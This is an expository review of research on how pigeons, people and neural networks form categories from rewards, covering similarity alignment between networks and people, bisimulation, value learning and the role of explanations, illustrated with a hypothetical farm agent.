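What the pigeons learned depended on which slides earned food. Soto and Wasserman (2014), in *Mechanisms of object recognition*, report that Edwards and Honig's pigeons learned quickly when food followed pecks at slides with people. When food followed pecks at slides without people, they learned as slowly as birds that had to memorize a random division of the slides. Aust and Huber later ran a cue-conflict test by placing people on backgrounds that had previously appeared without them. Pigeons that had earned food for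 slides with people relied on the person, while pigeons that had earned food for slides without people showed no clear preference. The two groups had therefore picked out different things, even though both had learned to separate the same two sets of slides.

### More pictures, broader categories

*Concept Learning in Animals* (Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment on how many examples a pigeon needs. Three groups of four birds learned to peck a different key for cats, flowers, cars and chairs. Every bird had 48 trials a day, but the groups saw different numbers of pictures.

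| Pictures per category | Days to reach 70% correct | Correct on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 27% |
| 4 | 11 | 45% |
| 12 | 22 | 62% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so birds that had seen one picture of each kind had learned almost nothing about cats or cars in general. In another experiment, pigeons learned the categories without ever seeing the same picture twice, averaging 70% correct over days 41 to 50.

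Soto and Wasserman explain these results with a model in which each picture activates many small visual elements. Some elements occur in most pictures of a category and others in only a few. After each choice, the model uses the Rescorla-Wagner rule to adjust the links between the active elements and the chosen response. The common elements have an advantage because they appear more often.

A simple case shows how large this advantage can be. Suppose every picture of a car activates one element common to all cars and ten elements of its own. With n pictures, the common element is active n times as often as any other, so it ends up n times as strong. A new car activates only the common element out of those the bird has learned about, and gets this share of the response to a familiar car:

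n / (n + 10)

The share is 9% with one training picture, 29% with four and 55% with twelve. The number ten is only illustrative, but the shares rise in the same order as the pigeons' accuracy. In the word-learning experiments, extra examples narrowed a category when they were all Dalmatians. But the pigeons' extra pictures varied in color, size, position and setting, which weakened the link with any one picture's details.

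Earlier training can prevent this broadening. In experiments by Soto and Wasserman, pigeons first learned an arbitrary sorting that split objects of the same kind between two keys. The researchers then dropped half of the pictures, so that the rest followed the ordinary categories. The birds already knew the right key for each remaining picture, so they learned little about what the pictures had in common, the same blocking effect seen in Kamin's rats. They later did worse with new objects than birds trained only on the ordinary categories. People showed the same effect.

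### Objects that look alike

Pigeons tend to group similar-looking objects even when the rewards discourage it. Soto and Wasserman describe a task in which pecking at only some members of a category earned food. Early in training, the birds pecked equally at rewarded and unrewarded members. They learned the exceptions later, one picture at a time.

Similarity also affects whether a narrow or a broad category is easier to learn. *Effect of between-category similarity on basic level superiority in pigeons* (Lazareva, Soto and Wasserman, 2010) reviews an earlier experiment in which pigeons sorted the same photographs in two ways. On some trials they chose among four keys, one each for cars, chairs, flowers and people, and on others between two keys, one for cars and chairs and one for flowers and people. The birds learned the narrow categories faster for cars and chairs. For flowers and people,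 they learned the broad category slightly faster, though the difference was not statistically significant. They also tended to confuse flowers and people.

To test whether similarity was the reason, Lazareva and colleagues first measured it separately. They removed the backgrounds from photographs, balanced the colors, rewarded pecks at one category and counted the mistaken pecks at the others. By this measure, cars were similar to people and chairs to flowers. The researchers then taught other pigeons these pairings, and the birds learned the broad groups before the narrow ones. English has no name for either pairing, and a person would probably have grouped cars with chairs as man-made things.

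### Joining objects that look different

Visual similarity can't explain every group that pigeons form. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* (Pusch, Clark and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes perceptual categories, whose members look alike, from concepts, whose members may have nothing visible in common but signal the same consequences. Learning to peck the same key for cars and chairs doesn't demonstrate a concept, because the bird might have learned two separate rules that require the same response. A better test is whether something new that the bird learns about cars carries over to chairs.

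Astley and Wasserman (1998), in *Novelty and functional equivalence in superordinate categorization by pigeons*, ran this test in three steps:

1. The pigeons learned one response for people and chairs, and another for cars and flowers.
2. They learned a third response for people and a fourth for cars, while the researchers withheld chairs and flowers.
3. The researchers brought back the chairs and flowers and offered the two new responses.

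The birds gave chairs the new response they had learned for people, and gave flowers the one they had learned for cars. They also did this with new photographs. They had never earned food for these responses to chairs or flowers, so the transfer must have come from the first step.

In that experiment, a shared response joined the objects. Astley and Wasserman (1999), in *Superordinate Category Formation in Pigeons*, found that a shared reward can also join dissimilar things. They paired classes of dissimilar pictures by giving both the same delay before food or the same probability of food. The pigeons then learned a choice response for one class in each pair, and in the test they gave the same response to the other class.

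A further experiment tested whether the birds had grouped the pictures by the exact terms of the reward or by how good it was. Some pictures signaled food after 1 second or after 15, while others signaled it with a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. The pigeons' choices suggested that they had grouped the short-delay pictures with the high-probability ones and the long-delay pictures with the low-probability ones. *Superordinate Categorization Via Learned Stimulus Equivalence* (2001) extended this to the amount of food and found that choices learned for pictures signaling different numbers of pellets transferred to pictures signaling different delays.

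These experiments show that reward can lead to grouping things that look different, but what the group shares is closer to "equally good" than to "good for the same thing". A pigeon that grouped objects by value might put a tool and a snack together if both led to food equally well. Appearance still matters. Lazareva and colleagues cite evidence that pigeons are less able to form a group through a shared response when its members look very different.

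Soto and Wasserman acknowledge that their model can't produce this transfer, because it links visual elements directly to responses and doesn't represent the group as a whole. They suggest that pigeons might represent the group in the nidopallium caudolaterale, a part of the forebrain where some neurons respond similarly to different-looking pictures that require the same response.

A group formed this way also has no obvious rule for including new kinds of objects. The pigeons could recognize new photographs of chairs because chairs look alike, but nothing in their training would have indicated whether a lamp belonged with the chairs or with the flowers. Similarly, if a shared reward led the farm agent to group wheat with carrots, the agent would still have no basis for including or excluding iron ore until it had touched some.

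### How people find the rewarded feature

To judge an object it has never tried, a learner needs a visible sign of its worth. In *Humans combine value learning and hypothesis testing strategically*, Song, Baah and colleagues (2022) studied how people find such signs when objects have several features and rewards are unreliable. In their online game, 102 participants built icons by choosing from three colors, three shapes and three textures. They could also let the computer pick any of these features at random.

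In each game, one, two or all three of these dimensions mattered, and each one that mattered had one rewarding feature. An icon earned a point 20% of the time if it had none of the rewarding features and 80% of the time if it had all of them. Each participant played 18 games of 30 trials. In half of the games, the researchers told them how many dimensions mattered, but never which ones. Participants earned about 90% as much as a nearly optimal program.

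Song and colleagues compared four accounts of how people did this:

- In value learning, the player keeps a running value for each of the nine features. After each trial, the Rescorla-Wagner rule updates the values of the features in the icon, and all the others fade.
- In hypothesis testing, the player tries one rule at a time, such as "red squares", and switches to a random new rule when the current one earns too little.
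- In the hybrid, the player also tests one rule at a time but chooses the next rule using the learned feature values.
- In the Bayesian account, the player weighs all the possible rules at once, as Xu and Tenenbaum's word learner did.

A player can build an icon in 64 ways, so random guessing would give each choice a probability of about 0.016. The hybrid gave players' actual choices an average probability of 0.202, compared with 0.160 for hypothesis testing, 0.118 for value learning and 0.045 for the Bayesian account. People relied more on hypothesis testing when they knew that only one dimension mattered, and more on value learning when they knew that several did.

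The value-learning part resembles the one-unit network on the farm, because every feature present gets some of the credit. Similarly, in games where only one dimension mattered but the researchers hadn't said so, participants more often reported that an irrelevant feature was rewarding. But they could correct such mistakes by testing hypotheses. Someone who suspects that red is rewarded can choose red every time and leave shape and texture to chance, which separates red from the other features. The farm agent can't do this if every rewarded plant is both yellow-orange and a crop. A person on the farm who suspected that color mattered could test this by touching the plastic wheat.

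Learning about features helps only if the features predict reward. In *Feature-based learning improves adaptability without compromising precision* (Farashahi, Rowe and colleagues, 2017), people chose between colored shapes whose chances of reward changed every 48 trials. When color and shape together predicted reward well, models that learned a value for each feature fitted people's choices better than models that learned a separate value for each whole object. Otherwise, the object-based models fitted better. In two further experiments, where the chances of reward stayed fixed but features predicted them imperfectly, people began by learning about features and gradually switched to learning about objects.

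Objects that vary along three dimensions, with three options each, can take 27 forms but have only nine features between them, so learning a value for each feature is faster than learning one for each object. Feature values also give an immediate estimate for an object nobody has tried, although that estimate may be wrong. Values for whole objects can capture any grouping, including one that contains wheat and iron ore but not plastic wheat, but they provide no estimate for a new object.

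### Merging objects without losing reward

Reinforcement learning theory has a precise version of "good for the same thing". A state is a situation the agent can be in, and a state abstraction treats several states as one. The strictest common kind is called bisimulation. It puts two states, s and t, in the same group if they satisfy two conditions for every action a and every group C:

R(s, a) = R(t, a)

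P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a)

R is the expected reward for taking the action, and P is the probability that the next state belongs to group C. The definition does not refer to appearance. Suppose the farm agent stands in front of one of four objects and can either touch it or wait. Waiting earns no reward and leaves the state unchanged.

| Object | Points for touching it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
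| Ripe wheat | 1 | bare soil |
| Carrot | 1 | bare soil |
| Plastic wheat | 0 | plastic wheat |
| Stone | 0 | stone |

The second condition refers to the groups being defined, so the usual method starts with a rough grouping and refines it. Sorting by reward alone puts wheat with carrots, and plastic wheat with stones and bare soil, which earn nothing when touched. The method then checks where each action leads. Touching wheat or a carrot leads to the second group, and touching anything in the second group leads back to that group, since bare soil, for example, stays bare soil. Neither group needs splitting, so the grouping is final. It puts plastic wheat with stones rather than with the real wheat it looks like.

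An agent given only each object's group could earn as much reward as one given full information. A plan works equally well from any member of a group, because at every step it brings the same rewards and the same chances of reaching each group.

Now suppose that wheat leaves stubble, which grows back into ripe wheat if the agent waits. Stubble no longer belongs with stones, because waiting beside it leads to the first group. Once stubble has its own group, wheat and carrots separate too, because touching them leads to different groups. They still earn the same point, but harvesting wheat makes another harvest possible.

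The pigeons seem to have grouped signals that bisimulation would keep separate, since food after one second and food with a probability of 0.9 are different consequences. An abstraction based only on expected value could group those signals.

Bisimulation shows which states an agent can merge without losing reward, but an agent doesn't have to merge them. A network could use one set of weights to recognize wheat and another to recognize carrots, and earn just as much reward. The theory also covers only objects whose rewards and consequences are known, so it can't show how a network will treat iron ore the first time it sees some.

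DeepMind's Atari agent, which learned to play video games from the score, provided an early sign that reward can lead a network to encode different-looking situations similarly. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues mapped the encodings in the agent's last hidden layer and found that some Space Invaders screens lay close together although they looked different. The screens differed in the bunkers that shield the player, but bunkers matter little near the end of a level. These were selected examples of whole screens with similar expected rewards, so they don't show that the network had grouped objects by their use.

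Astley and Wasserman's three-step test could be adapted for networks. An experimenter could reward an agent equally for wheat and iron ore, then change the reward for wheat alone and see whether the agent's response to ore also changed. A control agent with no earlier training on ore would show how much of that change came from wheat and ore looking alike.

Some designers build object categories into their agents. In *Object-Category Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that objects in the same category should behave alike, so an agent should learn about each category separately. Their system finds objects in images, sorts them into clusters by appearance and uses a separate small network for each cluster. In Crafter, a survival game with 18 kinds of resources, terrain and objects, it earned an average reward of 8.14, while two earlier object-based methods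 earned 3.58 and 3.48.

The clusters came from images before the agent had earned any reward, so the result shows that categories based on looks can help an agent, not that reward creates categories based on use. Such clusters work well in a game where things that look alike behave alike, but on the farm they might group plastic wheat with real wheat.

### Sorting objects by what happens to them

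A robot can learn what objects do without any reward, by acting on them and predicting the results. Kilic, Kartal and colleagues tried this with a simulated robot arm in *Joint Discovery of Object and Action Symbols through Effect Prediction* (July 2026). The arm pushed, grasped and moved a ball, a cube and long blocks in three orientations, 1,000 times each. A network received a depth image of the object and a record of the arm's movements, and had to predict how the object would move and what forces and contact the arm would sense.

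The network first had to compress the object into three binary digits and the action into five. Objects could share a code without worsening the predictions only if they reacted to the arm in similar ways. This requirement is close to the second condition for bisimulation, but it uses measured effects instead of groups.

Kilic and colleagues then introduced five new objects, including a torus (a doughnut-shaped ring) and a T-shaped block. The arm tried three random actions on each one. For every code the network had learned, it predicted their effects, then assigned the object the code whose predictions had the smallest average error. For comparison, the researchers also had the network assign codes to the torus and the T-block from the depth image alone.

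| New object | Category from its image | Category from its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Torus | ball | cube |
| T-block | long block, one orientation | long block, another orientation |

The torus looked like a ball to the network but didn't roll freely when the arm pushed it. The T-block resembled long blocks in two orientations, but the arm had to grasp it like only one of them. The robot used categories to plan how to move the two objects to a target or stack them on a block. With categories based on effects, it succeeded more often at stacking them and placed them somewhat more accurately, though the evidence for better placement was borderline.

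The comparison gave an advantage to the effect-based method, which got three trials with each new object while the image-based method got none. The image-based categories also came from a network that had learned to predict effects, so the test compared two ways of classifying a new object more than two ways of forming categories. It does show how a robot can group an object with others that look different, though the robot has to try the object first, as the farm agent would have to touch the ore.

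Predicting effects also gives a network much more information than a reward does. At each step, Kilic's network had to predict the object's position, the forces on the arm and the contact in the gripper. An agent rewarded only for stacking would get a single number. That reward would train it to distinguish a torus from a ball only if the difference affected its score.

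## Odd-one-out judgments: comparing category boundaries in networks and people

Most of the tests described so far set two or three cues against each other in objects that researchers chose for the purpose. Psychologists have a more general way to find out which things a person groups together, which is to show three pictures and ask which one doesn't belong. Someone who sees a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake and picks the cake has in effect judged the tapir and the sheep to be the most similar pair. A network can answer the same question, so researchers can compare its groupings with people's across thousands of objects.

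People and networks both pick the cake as the odd one out. Lampinen and Greff (2025) give two harder examples in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*. When the pictures show lemons, a red telephone booth and a gazelle, people disagree with one another. When they show a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision networks pick the cat. Lampinen and Greff attribute the networks' choice to superficial features such as background color and texture.

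### How a network's choice is computed

A network encodes each picture as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. A common way to compare two embeddings, x and y, is cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the lists as vectors, so that only their direction matters. Two embeddings that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0. The network's odd one out is the picture left out of the most similar pair.

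Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the first measures how sandy a picture's colors are and the second measures how much the creature in it looks like a furry mammal. The fox is (4, 2), the starfish (4, 0) and the cat (1, 2). The similarity between the fox and the starfish is (4 × 4 + 2 × 0) / (4.47 × 4) = 0.89.

| Pair | Similarity | Similarity with color halved |
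|---|---|---|
| Fox and starfish | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Fox and cat | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Starfish and cat | 0.45 | 0.24 |

In the middle column, the fox and the starfish are the closest pair, so the network picks the cat. Halving every color number makes the fox and the cat the closest pair, so the network picks the starfish, as people do. The two sets of embeddings contain the same information and differ only in how heavily they weight color.

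### Two-thirds agreement

The largest collection of human odd-one-out answers uses images from a set called THINGS. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2024) reports that the set has more than 26,000 images of 1,854 kinds of object, and that people gave 4.7 million answers using one image of each kind. Those 1,854 images form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the answers cover less than half a percent of them.

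Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets in which a network gives the same answer as a person. Guessing would score 33%. The practical upper limit is about 67%, because that is how often people agree with one another. For example, if 60% of people pick the starfish, 30% the cat and 10% the fox, the best single answer matches only 60% of them.

Odd-one-out accuracy is one measure of representational alignment, which is how closely a network's similarities between objects match people's. Another is the correlation between a network's similarities and people's ratings of the same pairs. Some good image classifiers align poorly by either measure. Two that had learned ImageNet's labels had an odd-one-out accuracy of 35% on THINGS, barely better than guessing.

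### Spreading human judgments with a teacher

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, developed a method called AligNet to bring such networks closer to people, and *Nature* published the work in 2025. The obvious approach would be to train each network on the THINGS answers. But these cover so few images that a powerful network soon overfits them and forgets earlier skills, as Lampinen and Greff explain. AligNet uses a teacher network instead:

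1. The researchers took a large version of SigLIP and froze its weights. They then fitted a linear transformation of its embeddings, x′ = Wx + b, to people's answers. Halving the color numbers in the fox example is a simple transformation of this kind. The network's accuracy on THINGS rose from 44% to 62%.
2. They ran ImageNet's 1.28 million training images through this teacher, sorted them into clusters, and drew ten million triplets with two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher's answers to these triplets stood in for people's.
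3. They trained other networks, the students, to reproduce the answers. A penalty kept the students' weights near their starting values, to preserve what they already knew.

The teacher supplies probabilities instead of single answers. It compares embeddings by x · y without dividing by their lengths, which gives 4 for the fox and starfish, 5 for the fox and cat, and 1 for the starfish and cat in the version with halved color. Raising e to each of these numbers and dividing by the total turns them into probabilities of 0.27, 0.72 and 0.01. The student therefore learns that the fox and cat are the likeliest pair, but also that the fox and starfish are a reasonable alternative. If p stands for the teacher's three probabilities and q for the student's, training reduces

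Σ p log(p / q)

which is zero only when the two sets match.

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of judgments, called Levels, from 473 people. Its coarse triplets show images from three different categories, its fine triplets show three images from one category, and its boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. The table gives each student's percent accuracy before and after AligNet.

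| Network and its original training | Coarse | Fine | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet labels | 36 → 68 | 46 → 60 | 89 → 94 |
| ViT-L, ImageNet labels | 35 → 69 | 41 → 60 | 94 → 94 |
| CapPa, writing captions | 43 → 66 | 49 → 60 | 70 → 93 |
| SigLIP, images paired with text | 47 → 68 | 53 → 61 | 82 → 94 |
| DINOv1, images without labels | 52 → 66 | 63 → 63 | 90 → 94 |
| DINOv2, images without labels | 57 → 69 | 58 → 62 | 90 → 93 |
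| Human reliability | 62 | 66 | 89 |

Before AligNet, ViT-L was nearly perfect on boundary triplets but near chance on coarse ones. Training on ImageNet's labels had separated the categories, but the distances between them bore little relation to how people group them. In ViT-B, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colors or backgrounds. If an agent started from such a network, a reward for touching a lizard might spread to fruit before it spread to other animals. After AligNet, lizards lay closer to the other animals.

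Some networks already had the necessary information in their embeddings. When the researchers left SigLIP's weights unchanged and only fitted a linear transformation to the THINGS answers, it reached 68% on coarse triplets, the same as with full AligNet training. ViT-B reached only 41% with the transformation alone, so its weights had to change too.

Human judgments account for only part of the gains. In a control experiment, the students copied a SigLIP teacher that had not been adjusted to people's answers. ViT-B still rose from 36% to 56% on coarse triplets, nearly two-thirds of its improvement with the adjusted teacher, but DINOv2 fell from 57% to 49%.

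General-purpose models that answer in words did fairly well without such training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, scored 61% on both coarse and fine triplets and 90% on boundary triplets.

### Scoring higher than people do

After AligNet, every student scored above human reliability on the coarse and boundary triplets. But Muttenthaler and colleagues scored students and people differently, so this doesn't mean that the students judged similarity better than people.

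Five people answered each triplet. The researchers measured reliability by checking whether each person's answer matched the most common answer among the other four. If three people pick the starfish, one the cat and one the fox, only the three starfish answers match, so reliability is 60%. The researchers scored networks against the most common answer among all five, so a network that always gave that answer would score 100%, however much individuals disagreed.

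On THINGS, where a network has to match individual answers, the best student scored 62.5%, below the human figure. Even on the coarse triplets, the best student disagreed with the majority 31% of the time, although a majority of five people is only a rough guide to what most people would say.

AligNet also raised the networks' uncertainty on the triplets that people found hard. On the coarse triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times was between −0.01 and 0.18 before AligNet and about 0.5 after it.

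### Learning a category from one example

Agreement with people about similarity matters more for which category a network picks if it also changes how the network generalizes from new examples. To test whether it does, Muttenthaler and colleagues froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings, using one labeled image per class. Across four networks and ten image sets, AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of the 40 cases. On a set of pet breeds, it raised DINOv2's accuracy to 2.7 times its earlier level.

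A second test used the BREEDS benchmarks, in which the training and test images come from different subgroups of the same broad category, much like learning "dog" from some breeds and then recognizing others. AligNet improved accuracy for every network on all four benchmarks. It also raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify.

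These results are better evidence about categories than the odd-one-out scores, because the networks had to extend a label to new things. But the classifier had to assign every object to one of a fixed list of classes, with no option for objects that belonged to none of them, whereas an agent on the farm can leave an object alone.

### The dimensions behind similarity

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which properties a model and a person both use. To look for those properties, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, had vision-language models rate the similarity of every pair of 360 rock photographs (64,620 pairs) from 1 to 9. They then used multidimensional scaling, which places objects in a space so that similar ones lie close together, and rotated and stretched each model's eight-dimensional space to fit one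 derived from people's ratings.

GPT-4o's positions correlated with people's at 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but only 0.32 for red or green hue. When the researchers used ten dimensions for its space instead of eight, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80, so GPT-4o's ratings reflected hue, but less strongly than people's.

They then used each space to predict how people had sorted 120 rocks into ten categories. The prediction came from an exemplar model, a standard psychological theory in which people compare a new object with remembered examples. Each example contributes a similarity of

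s = e^(−c·d)

where d is its distance from the new object and c determines how quickly similarity fades. The more total similarity a category's examples have to the object, the more likely people are to choose that category. With GPT-4o's space, the model explained 89.5% of the variation in people's choices, compared with 83.5% for the space built from people's own ratings and 55% for one from ResNet-50.

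Sanders and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's ratings act as a less noisy version of people's. Most pairs of rocks had ratings from only one or two people, so the human space had a lot of random error. When the researchers added five more properties that people had rated, GPT-4o's advantage shrank to less than a percentage point.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B's dimensions matched people's best, with an average correlation of 0.76 against 0.75 for GPT-4o, but the model was not the best at predicting people's categories. Its space explained only 76% of the variation in people's choices.

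### Rewards for a learner with human-like similarities

None of these networks learned from rewards. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether human-like similarities help a learner that does. In their motivating example, a robot is penalized for stealing candy, and its owner would want it to avoid other harmful acts without first trying each one.

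In the simplest case, the penalty spreads to other actions in proportion to their similarity to stealing candy, as a new fact about a Dalmatian did in the network that Saxe and colleagues analyzed. Suppose the penalty is −10. If stealing candy has a similarity of 0.8 to stealing a bicycle and 0.2 to eating candy, the robot predicts −8 for stealing the bicycle and −2 for eating candy. A robot that judges similarity by the object involved might reverse these similarities, and would then avoid eating candy but steal the bicycle.

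The experiment used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a storekeeper or paying for a coffee. People rated how moral each action was from 0 to 100, and other people rated how similar the actions were. At each step, the learner chose one of ten actions and received a reward close to that action's average moral rating. It learned about 25 of the actions for 1,000 steps, then chose among the other 25 for another 1,000 steps without further learning. Wynn and colleagues counted a choice as bad if the action was rated below 50.

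The learner used kernel regression, which predicts rewards from a fixed table of similarities. The researchers took the tables from 16 text-embedding models and several versions of GPT, and measured how well each table correlated with people's ratings. The correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, so even the closest match was only moderate.

On the unseen actions, learners with more human-like tables made fewer bad choices, with a correlation of −0.69 between alignment and bad choices. The correlation was stronger, at −0.77, when the researchers measured alignment only on pairs of one familiar and one unseen action, which determine how a reward generalizes to new actions.

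The results during learning were less clear. Learners with more human-like tables earned more reward but made slightly more bad choices, with a correlation of 0.14. Wynn and colleagues report that the extra bad choices were mostly actions rated just below 50, and that severely bad choices were rarer. The results were broadly similar when the experiment was repeated with nine other ratings, such as fairness and honesty. The exception was the difficulty of an action, for which alignment brought no reliable benefit on unseen actions.

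Text models that match people's similarity ratings might also be better in other ways, so the correlations alone don't prove that alignment caused the improvement. Two further experiments provide more direct evidence. When the researchers gradually blended people's similarity ratings into each model's table, performance improved for all the models. They also compared a table made entirely from people's ratings with one based only on the length of each description:

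| Similarity table | Reward | Bad choices while learning | Bad choices on unseen actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | Morality | 38 | 18 |
| Text length | Morality | 594 | 438 |
| People's ratings | Text length | 72 | 476 |
| Text length | Text length | 31 | 531 |

In the last two rows the reward was the length of the description, and a bad choice was a short one. People's sense of similarity helped a great deal with morality but not with text length, where both tables generalized poorly. Human-like similarities therefore help when the reward follows distinctions that people make, but not for every reward.

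In simulations, Wynn and colleagues corrupted the table of similarities by varying amounts. Beyond a certain level of corruption, the learner did worse than one that learned about each action separately, without the table.

The researchers also had nine large language models choose actions based on the descriptions and past rewards. Most averaged fewer than one bad choice, and alignment correlated only weakly with the number they made. These models already had extensive training on human preferences, so the task left little room for improvement.

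### Inferring values with the wrong concepts

In Wynn's experiment, people supplied the reward directly. A machine can also try to work out what people value by watching them, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that sharing someone's values first requires sharing the concepts they think in. One of their examples is a young child who believes that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one. An adult and this child could both want to divide the juice fairly and still disagree about which division is fair.

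*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) had already explained what this means for an observer. Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery's courtyard only by cutting through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know that any of the buildings are unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers fast food.

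A calculation shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose the observer sees Alice make three trips. On two, the bakery is inside the courtyard and she goes to the restaurant. On the third, the bakery is on an open street and she goes there. Assume that she picks her favorite 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both places, and that the observer starts with no opinion about which she prefers.

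An observer who takes it for granted that she knows about the unlocked buildings compares two explanations:

- prefers the bakery: 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0024
- prefers the restaurant: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0451

The probability that Alice prefers the bakery is then 0.0024 / (0.0024 + 0.0451), or 5%. A second observer sees the same trips and differs only in giving equal weight to the possibility that she doesn't know, in which case both courtyard trips would have ended at the restaurant whatever she preferred. Averaging over the two possibilities gives 0.476 for the bakery and 0.048 for the restaurant, so the probability that she prefers the bakery is 91%.

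Rane and colleagues recreated this situation in small mazes, where light blue notches in dark blue blocks represented the unlocked buildings. When the walker ignored the notches, the standard algorithm confidently inferred the wrong preference. An algorithm that inferred the walker's concepts and preferences together inferred the correct preference.

The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hard case, where the walker preferred a goal that seemed out of reach, 70% inferred the right preference. In the other three cases, 98% or 99% did. People can therefore reason about someone else's concepts, but the researchers had told them that some walkers might not notice the notches, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would think of this by themselves. The successful algorithm had similar help, since it was given the two possible ways of seeing the maze.

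On the farm, an observer might see the farmer walk past wild blackberries every day and infer they are worthless. If the farmer doesn't know they are edible, a reward based on this inference would teach the agent to ignore something the farmer would want. That would be a misspecified reward rather than goal misgeneralization.

### Similarities don't fix a boundary

A network's similarity judgments could all match a person's even if their category boundaries differ. Suppose both rate unripe wheat as 0.8 similar to ripe wheat, plastic wheat as 0.6 and iron ore as 0.1. If the network extends a reward to anything above 0.5 and the person to anything above 0.7, only the network includes plastic wheat. Their odd-one-out answers would still be identical, because the task shows only which pair is most similar, not how similar something must be to belong to the category. In the rock study, too, the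 researchers had to set c, the rate at which similarity fades, by fitting the exemplar model to people's classifications.

Dorszewski and colleagues found that training can make a network's categories more coherent without consistently bringing its similarity judgments closer to people's. They linked each image to its near neighbors and measured how often the shortest path between two members of a category stayed inside the category. Training six networks to classify ImageNet raised this measure by 27 percentage points on average. The networks' odd-one-out accuracy, which measures agreement with people, hardly changed on average, though individual networks ranged from a gain of 10 points to a loss of 7.

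Average accuracy can also hide errors on the objects that matter most. Each of the 1,854 objects in THINGS appears in only 0.16% of the possible triplets, so a network could badly misplace one and lose at most 0.16 percentage points of accuracy. If that object were plastic wheat, the error could determine what the farm agent collects.

People also change their groupings to suit a purpose. Someone planning dinner would group wheat with blackberries, while someone decorating a gate might group it with plastic wheat. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models ignore this context, and that similarity judgments may vary between individuals and cultures. A reward usually concerns one purpose, which general similarity judgments may not reflect.

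Wynn's experiment is the closest of these to the farm, but its learner could not change its table of similarities. A deep network trained by reward can change its embeddings as it learns, so it might lose a human-like arrangement it started with. The network's actions also determine what it encounters next, whereas Wynn's learner chose from lists of descriptions and the classifiers in the AligNet tests took no actions.

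A more direct test would give two agents the same network, one with the original weights and one with weights adjusted by AligNet. Both would train on the same ambiguous reward, with many random seeds, and then choose between objects that separate the candidate categories. People would see the same rewarded examples and choose between the same objects. If the adjusted agents agreed with people more often than the unadjusted agents did, alignment would have changed which category they learned from the reward.

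## Naming the relevant feature: explanations and instructions

Someone who gives a reward can also say what it was for. Hill's agent received the word "dax" before it acted, but nothing in its training indicated whether the pencil's shape or its color had earned the points. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) supplied that kind of information in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* and measured its effect.

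The agents entered a room with four objects and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out. In the two-dimensional version, the objects varied in color, texture, shape and position, and one object was unique in one of these respects. It might be the only green one, for example. In the other respects the objects matched in pairs, such as two triangles and two pentagons, so the agent had to compare all the objects to find the right one.

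During training, the environment produced two kinds of sentence. A property explanation, given before the agent chose, described the object it was facing. A reward explanation came after the choice and identified the feature that made it right or wrong. The agent had to predict these sentences and did not receive them as input. It took the tests without any language.

Agents that predicted explanations chose correctly 91% of the time in two dimensions and 93% in a three-dimensional version. Agents with the same rewards but no explanations chose correctly 62% and 30% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In two dimensions, the agents without explanations fully solved the task only when the odd object differed in position. They partly learned color and hardly learned shape or texture.

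### Three features, one reward

A second experiment made the rewards ambiguous. In every training episode, the rewarded object was unique in color, shape and texture at once. In the test, one object was unique in color, another in shape, a third in texture, and the fourth in none of these. Lampinen and colleagues trained one group of agents without explanations and three groups with explanations that mentioned only one of the features. All four groups earned rewards by the same rule.

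| Feature | Choices that followed it, no explanations | Choices that followed it, explanations about that feature |
|---|---|---|
| Color | 55% | 95% |
| Shape | 24% | 88% |
| Texture | 15% | 86% |

Without explanations, the agents favored color, which was also the easiest of the three features to read out from Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks. Explanations about texture made agents follow texture, the feature they had otherwise used least. Each group had only three seeds, but the differences between groups are far larger than the spread between seeds.

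The agents could work out what the words referred to because colors and shapes appeared in different combinations across episodes. The odd object might be a green square in one room and a purple square in the next, so "square" could not mean green.

### What predicting an explanation changes

The agent's network has an encoder for images and a memory, and several separate outputs use the memory's state. One output chooses actions and another generates the explanation. In simplified form, training reduces

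total loss = L_reward + λ · L_explanation

L_reward is the usual reinforcement learning loss, and λ was about 0.03 in the main experiments. L_explanation is the sum of −log q over the words of the correct sentence, where q is the probability the network gave each word. If the right word is "square" and the network gives it a probability of 0.25, that word adds 1.39 to L_explanation, compared with 0.05 if the probability is 0.95.

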